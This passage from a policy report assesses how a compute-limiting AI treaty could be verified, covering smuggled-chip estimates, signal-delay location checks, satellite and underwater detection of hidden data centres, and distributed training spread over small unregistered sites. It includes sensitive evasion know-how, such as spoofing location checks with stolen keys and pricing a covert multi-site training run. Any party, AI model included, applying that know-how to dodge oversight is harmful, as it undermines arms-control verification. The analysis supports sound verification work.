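| Epoch AI, from the grey market, through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
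| Epoch AI, both methods combined | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. Zakaria began with the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's grey-market method uses the CNAS estimates of sellers and sales. Epoch AI's first method is more independent, but its result depends on the assumed detection rate.

Even the low end of the combined range would be a serious failure under a strict treaty. That many chips could fill 29 hidden clusters of 10,000 H100s each, although the real chips are spread among many buyers. One alleged scheme on Epoch AI's list involved about 5,600 H100s. A single owner running them together at the rate assumed earlier would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

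### What smuggling reveals about state evasion

The Chinese government did not agree to these controls, and selling restricted chips is legal in China. Sellers could therefore advertise, which let reporters find them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. University purchases appeared in government records, and Chinese customs officials recorded imports from Malaysia that Malaysia did not report as exports.

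A government breaking a treaty it had signed would hide all of this. It could buy chips through its intelligence services, keep the purchases out of public records and falsify its customs figures. The assumed detection rate of 25% comes from a fairly open market, so it may be too high for a secret state programme. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes buying restricted chips had ties to the government and its defence industry. Those ties make it plausible that officials tolerated smuggling, but they do not prove that the government directed any of it.

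Smuggled servers sold for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At that markup, 10,000 chips that normally cost $300 million would cost $450–600 million. The extra expense may discourage a start-up, but it is small for a major government.

A treaty would also give verifiers advantages that American officials lack. No inspector can enter a Chinese data centre to look for smuggled chips, and the United States has no agreed right to see sales records there. Sellers in Malaysia or Singapore had few reasons to refuse a profitable order before their own governments began to intervene. CNAS cites one intervention in which Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. If both governments had to account for every chip, a missing server would be evidence of a violation. The smuggling record therefore gives a fair idea of what happens when a state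 tolerates evasion and nobody can inspect its territory, but not of the detection rate under a treaty that allows inspections.

A Chinese company can also evade controls without moving chips, by renting them in another country and sending its work there over the internet. Location checks would miss this because the chips stay where they should be. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. That month the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. At the same assumed rate, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, so a strict treaty would need a much lower limit.

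### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

For chips that move, location verification would be cheaper than sending inspectors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a way for owners to show that they still have their chips. One method relies on the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed.

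A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it at once, and the server measures the total time. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel in both directions, so the greatest possible distance is:

d = v × t / 2

Here v is the speed of the signal and t is the time between question and answer. Light in optical fibre travels at only about 200 km per millisecond, so the result depends on which speed the verifier assumes.

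Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is in neighbouring Singapore. The verifier wants to be sure nobody has taken the chip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away.

| Time to answer | Greatest distance at the speed of light | Greatest distance through fibre | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal travels faster than in fibre |
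| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A cautious verifier would use the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance, because signals travel faster by radio than through ordinary fibre. The reply after 20 ms would then be inconclusive. It would not prove smuggling either, since a slow network or a busy chip in Johor could cause the same delay. The method can show that a chip is near the server, but not that it is far away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

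The owner can add delay but cannot shorten the signal's travel time. The easier attack is to steal the chip's private key and put it in a computer near the server. That computer could then respond while the real chip runs in another country. Location checks therefore depend on protecting keys, as attestation does, and inspectors would again have to examine any chip that stopped responding.

For a treaty, the greater problem is precision. Measuring network delay works well for checking whether a chip has left Malaysia, but a government hiding chips from inspectors might move them only 10 km, to another building in the same city. At the speed of light, that adds less than 0.07 ms to the round trip, which normal variation in network traffic could easily mask. A server inside the declared building would help, but someone would have to guard it, and inspectors with that much access could count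 the chips themselves.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The United States may soon require location checks by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet passed that year's bill.

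The act would let the Commerce Department choose which methods to require. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. Under the March 2026 text, the department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose a requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text does not require audits to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips to replace missing ones or move suspicious equipment elsewhere. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

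The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, that the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

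NVIDIA's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. These customers matter because neoclouds probably own many untraced chips. The requirement shows that tracking is practical with customers who want to keep buying from NVIDIA. Tracking would be much harder if a government controlled the machines and wanted to defeat the software.

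The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the new location features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that location checks can protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips safely. The security risk depends largely on the design. A chip that only signs a random number reveals little beyond its identity and approximate distance, but an attacker could gain far more from software that can change settings or shut the chip down.

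China has objected to both tracking and remote shutdown. In July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain the alleged risks of both in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. China's objection is understandable, since an American company or government with a kill switch could disable Chinese data centres in a crisis. The Chip Security Act also applies only to exports, so American data centres would face no matching check. A treaty would need a check that both countries accepted, probably with servers under joint control and no way for one side to switch off the other's chips.

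### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

Governments could track new chips much more reliably than those already sold, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

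Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre, and compare the numbers at each stage. If a factory received enough memory for 100,000 AI chips but reported packaging only 90,000, it would have to account for the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the few factories involved, but they leave aside whether governments would agree to it. China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have to cooperate.

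Production records help less with the roughly 20 million chips already sold. They can show how many chips a factory shipped, but not where they are now, because many have since passed through server makers, distributors and resellers. If sales kept growing at the recent rate of about 2.5 times a year, chips sold before tracking began would make up only about 16% of the world's computing power after two years. But a treaty that restricted production would stop that growth, so the old chips would remain a large share for much longer. Each country would have to declare its old chips, and the verifier would have to search for undeclared ones.

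## Tests of finding hidden data centres

Searching for undeclared chips mostly means searching for the buildings that house them. Thousands of AI chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, so a large site is hard to disguise, but the signs weaken as the site gets smaller. The public evidence consists of only one small test on satellite images and several theoretical estimates, and intelligence agencies do not publish what they can detect.

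### What a data centre gives away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Much of that equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. A data centre also draws almost the same power day and night, unlike an office, which uses far less at night. Someone has to build the data centre, connect it to a power supply, buy the chips and cooling equipment, and then employ staff, who may reveal that it exists.

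Epoch AI uses several of these signs to map American data centres. It combines land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. The AI company xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis. A site with its own generators may not show up in a utility's records, but the generators leave other traces, such as turbine permits.

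A hostile government would not publish its permits, so a foreign verifier would need methods that require little cooperation, mainly satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft can take sharper pictures, and from the side as well as from above, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records are available only if the utility hands them over. Intercepting internet traffic would reveal little, because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help confirm a suspected site, especially an underground one, but they have to be close to it and so cannot be used to search a whole country.

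### A test on satellite images

In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on satellite pictures of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site in the sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW) but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

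Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that could find 53% of them would still miss four in a row about 5% of the time. The result also does not show the capacity below which detection fails, because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the program was tested on, which affects how far its success rate can be trusted. If it found 10 out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%; if it found 30 out of 30, as low as 90%. They also do not give a false alarm rate, which matters because a program could find every data centre by labelling every large building as one.

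Researchers can test a classifier only on data centres they already know about, and the owners of those sites had probably made no effort to hide them. Adding more such sites to the sample would not remove this limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and that a better-funded search might find smaller sites.

### How the signs fade with size

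The better reason to expect a break near 10 MW is physical. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need 10 MW. This conversion is rough. At the 1,472 watts per chip that Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave, 10 MW would supply only about 6,800 chips, but newer chips do more computation per watt.

A 10 MW site uses large water-cooled chillers or rows of tall cooling towers to remove heat, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

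Designs of 1 MW, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, have no cooling towers. They use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, about 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with a few cooling units outside, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar air conditioning.

Power use becomes less distinctive in the same way. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can draw 500 MW. A steady load of 1 MW could come from a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange.

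The table combines these descriptions with the training times used earlier, which assume each H100 runs at half its peak 8-bit rate. The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outdoor cooling | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
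|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | 117 days | 320 years |

Whether a verifier needs to find small sites depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with an outright ban. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one sets it at 10^25, and Scher and colleagues set it at 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27, so under the 10^27 limits a verifier could concentrate on larger sites, which are the easiest to see. Under the 10^24 limit, a single container running for four months would be a violation, and Koopmanschap and Barten found no outward sign that would distinguish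 it from an ordinary building's equipment. The higher limits become riskier each year because better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained with the same compute.

### False alarms across thousands of buildings

Even a good test raises many false alarms when it covers thousands of sites and almost none of them is illicit. Suppose one of 10,000 sites that look alike from outside hides an AI cluster, and a test catches it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites. The verifier can expect about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so each alarm has less than a 1% chance of being real. With 30,000 sites, the verifier would face about 300 false alarms.

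| Candidate sites | False alarms at a 1% rate | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The first row roughly describes data centres above 10 MW. The middle rows match the estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, but that estimate covers only buildings already labelled as data centres. The United States has millions of commercial electricity customers, and a steady load of 0.1 MW would not stand out among them, so the last row is closer to the real problem for a very small site. Most of these figures are worldwide, so a search of one country would have fewer candidates.

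As with audits of workloads, a second test would help. If the verifier checked the 300 flagged sites against electricity records, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, only about three innocent sites would remain. If the second test also catches 90% of hidden data centres, the chance of catching the real one would fall to 81%, and each remaining alarm would have about a one in five chance of being real. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend this combination because the two methods measure different things. But their errors are not fully independent. A large hospital, for example, has both big chillers and a steady load, so it could set off both tests.

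Inspectors would then have to visit the sites that remain suspicious. Ten teams, each visiting one site a week, would need 30 weeks to visit 300 sites, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in the first two weeks. The work should decrease after that if governments track every new chip from the factory, as the previous section described, because the verifier would mainly have to find the old chips once, when the agreement begins.

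Visits can also cause political problems. A foreign inspector who enters a suspicious building may find no AI chips but learn about a weapons laboratory or a company's production methods. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that every step to increase assurance can expose valuable information, while limits on what inspectors may see leave doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use those doubts to demand more checks.

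### Sites that a government hides

All the estimates so far assume that nobody tries to conceal the site. If someone does, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect sites near the upper end to be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^27 in about four months.

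This conclusion is a judgement, and they list concealment among the questions they have not investigated enough. They cite no trial in which one team hid a facility and another searched for it. The number of chips without a known owner, perhaps a million, is only a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The actual limit depends on how well intelligence agencies can detect one by combining images, intercepted messages, purchase records and informants, which outsiders cannot easily estimate.

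"Cannot rule out" is also a weaker statement than "would probably miss". A verifier with an 80% chance of finding a hidden site of 50,000 chips could not rule out that one existed, but those odds might still deter a government from building one.

### Data centres on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) is a detailed study of whether a state could run a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea and whether others would notice. It is based on published engineering data and did not include tests of any detector in the water.

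Underwater data centres already exist on a small scale. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the cylinder held dry nitrogen and had no people inside to knock cables loose. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan.

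Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, several hundred times the 0.24 MW that Natick drew. They estimate that it would fill 75 to 100 pods, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Undersea cables already carry far more than 200 MW, and the sea would provide the cooling.

Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can recover from many of them, but technicians often have to unplug a network connector, clean it and plug it back in, which they can't do inside a sealed pod on the seabed. The dry nitrogen that protects the chips does not prevent faults in the optical connections.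 An operator could install many spare connections and chips, but Teague and colleagues expect severe delays even then.

They then examined what a running cluster would reveal. A rough formula gives the warming of the water:

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

P is the heat released in watts, and c is the energy that warms a cubic metre of water by one degree, about 4 million joules. The current flows at v metres per second across a cluster w metres wide, and the heat mixes through a depth of d metres. Releasing 150 MW into a calm lake warms the water by about 0.7°C if the current is 0.005 metres per second, the cluster is 300 metres wide and the heat mixes through 35 metres. In summer, when the heat may mix through only the top 10 metres, the water warms by 2.4°C.

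A current of 0.17 metres per second would disperse the heat enough to keep the warming to about 0.3°C, even if 200 MW were released across a width of only 100 metres and mixed only 10 metres deep. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C, and most coastal currents are faster, so thermal satellites would probably miss the cluster except in shallow or calm water. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at the surface in one place.

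Sound is slightly more promising. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. An underwater microphone might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, though the estimate of its loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the verifier would usually have to place its microphones inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so confirming that the source is a data centre would probably take a sonar survey by an underwater vehicle. Teague and colleagues conclude that an agreement would need to permit such surveys explicitly.

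Building an underwater cluster is much easier to notice than running one. The pods are pressure vessels, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills. About 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. Most carry transponders that report their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that switch theirs off. This surveillance would miss the construction of a cluster finished before the agreement began, but repair ships would probably have to keep returning to it.

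Teague and colleagues think cheating is much less likely to happen at underwater sites than at hidden sites on land, where technicians can walk in and ordinary lorries can deliver the equipment. Watching cable ships may be worthwhile because it is cheap, but success in finding underwater sites would be little evidence that hidden sites on land could be found.

### Estimates for a covert state project

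The only numerical estimate for a whole country comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor AI development jointly. The group considered a Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the agreement. It gave an 80% probability that this effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

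*Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar figure, with the group expecting governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. All three figures come from the same team's work, so they do not independently support one another.

The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so 0.1% to 1.4% would be about 20,000 to 280,000. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 290,000, slightly above the top of that range. The range therefore looks optimistic, although inspectors under a treaty would have more access than American officials have today, and the Chinese government would have to gather the smuggled chips from many buyers.

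The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It also counts only unambiguous evidence, so American intelligence might strongly suspect a project that the estimate treats as undetected. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes more confidently that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a cheat could hide a training operation spread over several sites.

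The more important disagreement is over how much hidden compute an agreement can tolerate. A state with 20,000 H100s at one site would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. With 280,000, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks, which would break even the loosest of the four bans. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because its plan lets monitored companies keep improving their models, with far more compute than any secret project would have. The group calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a hidden 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Under a general halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, declared projects would stop advancing, so a secret project of the same size would have a much smaller lead to overcome.

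## Experiments and simulations of distributed training

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden site of that size matters little if it can only train models by itself. The 16-chip limit protects much less if one party can train a single model across many such sites. Slow connections between distant sites used to rule this out. Since 2023, researchers have cut the data that the sites must exchange by factors of hundreds or thousands, and several groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections.

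### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, which has one number per parameter. The groups then average their gradients and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. They do this at every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

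Data centres have connections fast enough for training. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put typical speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. An internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than the links between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through an example with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one set of gradients over a 60-megabit connection would take:

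2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The model needed about 235,000 steps, so training it this way would take more than 5,000 years.

### Training separately, then averaging

Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. Each site then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these movements and apply the result:

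θ_new = θ_old + α × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_R) / R

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, u_1 to u_R are the updates from R sites, and α sets the size of the combined step. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the separate copies. Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 30.

The basic method is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, which made local SGD work for language models, with up to 500 training steps between exchanges and only a small loss of quality. A later version sends part of the update while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

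The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Quality falls further as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

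Sites can also compress what they send. In Covenant-72B, the largest well-documented run of this kind, each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a reduction of about 146 times. Sites added what they had left out to later updates, so small changes were delayed but not lost. Together with an H of 30, this cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step.

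### Training runs over the internet

*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes an early trial, since followed by larger runs, that trained a model across three countries on two continents while keeping the chips busy 90–95% of the time.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites | 82% of time spent computing |
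| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites at once | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines | 63% of an H100 data centre's efficiency |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run across sites with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips each. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, slightly above the draft agreement's limit. In each round, the sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. An average of 16.9 sites contributed to each round. If every round took the same time, the run lasted about 80 days. At that pace, the same sites would have passed 10^24 FLOP in under six months.

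The resulting model was competent by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Developers have learned a lot about choosing training text since Llama 2, so better data may have hidden some loss of performance from distributed training. An earlier internet run, the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, scored 24.2% on MMLU at its first published checkpoint, about what random guessing would achieve.

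The connection speeds reported for Covenant-72B are puzzling. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second, and each site downloaded the updates from all the others. By the compression figures above, an update is about two gigabytes, so downloading 19 at that speed would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The numbers would fit if the limit applied to each of a site's eight chips, giving the site about four gigabits per second. In that case, Covenant-72B is weaker evidence about sites with ordinary household connections.

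Google DeepMind has used the approach between its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a separate comparison, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the distributed system used 88% of its capacity for useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional one.

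Nobody appears to have documented a larger training run over the internet since Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, disputes the record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. That model would have needed about 750 billion training tokens to match Covenant-72B's total computation. 0G Labs has promised to retrain it in public and release the results, which would let others check the claim.

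Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft agreement would allow, and roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2025. The public experiments are therefore just below the strictest proposed threshold and far below the others.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Most of these projects relied on volunteers or paid strangers, which a cheating government would not do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation directs the work across distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. They note that no project had become fully decentralised by mid-2025.

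OpenAI and Google have already trained models (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5) across several data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of sites, linked by 4,800 km of fibre, that could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Sites that big would be easy for a verifier to find.

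Decentralised projects instead struggle to get enough chips. Their largest runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, while leading companies' runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that decentralised projects will catch up this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to contribute that much hardware. This limit does little to protect a treaty, because a government can buy chips. It can also use the same equipment at every site and skip the elaborate checks that Covenant-72B needed to catch dishonest participants, but it would have difficulty keeping the sites secret.

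### Rahman's simulation of small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), who works at MIRI, used a simulation to estimate how much hardware a developer would need to exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules while avoiding registration. The developer keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the authorities are actively looking for them.

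The simulation allows 740 days for training. When chips and methods are improving quickly, a run that long would be pointless, because a rival could start later with better ones and still finish first. At recent rates of progress, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress enough to raise this limit to two years.

The simulator then converts the operations that the chips perform into the amount of computation a well-run data centre would need for the same result:

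Equivalent compute = operations performed × η × χ

The factor η covers the losses from distributed training. Long gaps between exchanges reduce efficiency by 2–10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many separate copies reduces it by 10–85%, depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. The factor χ covers the losses from a poor balance between model size and the amount of training text. A small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient.

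For the 10^25 FLOP case, the cheapest arrangement has 34 sites with 16 NVIDIA GH200 chips each. Every site can perform 3.168 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic:

1. All the sites together: 34 × 3.168 × 10^16 ≈ 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP/s
2. Over 740 days at peak speed: 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP
3. At 40% of peak speed, the utilisation that Rahman's results imply: 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP
4. After distributed-training losses (η = 0.37): 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP
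5. After adjusting for the unbalanced model (χ = 0.625): 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The 544 chips would cost about $15 million at $28,000 each, and servers and networking would roughly double that to $31 million. Buildings, electricity and staff would be extra.

Legal thresholds count the operations performed, which is the figure in the third step. By that count, the 34 sites would exceed the EU's threshold almost threefold, and about 13 sites would be enough to cross it. Rahman's estimate of $31 million is therefore the cost of training a model roughly as good as the threshold implies, and just crossing the threshold would cost less.

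| Target | Sites | Chips | η | Equivalent compute after both adjustments | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 1,616 | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 31,250 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

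Going from the 10^25 case to the 10^26 case multiplies the cost by about 120 but the equivalent compute by only about three. In the 10^26 case, the largest, the developer splits each copy of the model between two sites, which then have to communicate constantly over slow connections. The published figures imply that the chips would run at under 3% of their peak speed.

### Weighing the simulation

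Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulation applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. Covenant-72B provides a partial check on this extrapolation. It compressed updates far more than Rahman had first assumed, with little apparent harm, and he raised the simulator's compression setting to match. But it used only about 20 sites and less than 1% of the compute in the largest case.

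Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives an efficiency of about 0.50 for 34 sites, so Rahman's 0.37 is more cautious. Both estimates draw on the same DiLoCo experiments, so they are not independent. Rahman considers the thresholds clearly within reach but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Less favourable assumptions about models split across eight sites reduce the equivalent compute of a 2,000-site network by about half.

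Some of the simulation's assumptions favour a developer who is cheating. The 10^25 case would use about 29 trillion tokens of text, roughly twice as many as Llama 3 405B used, and the simulation treats all of it as new and of good quality. A developer who ran out of new text would have to repeat some, and the model would learn less from each repetition. Rahman also assumes that all sites finish each round together, although he expects existing techniques to handle sites that are late or fail.

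Two years is a long time to avoid discovery, but Rahman argues that the simulated networks would still pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins in six months. That claim seems too strong for the networks in the table. In six months, the 34 sites would complete only a quarter of the work, equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This would break the draft agreement's limit but not reach the EU's threshold, even counting raw operations. Completing all the work in six months would take at least four times as many sites.

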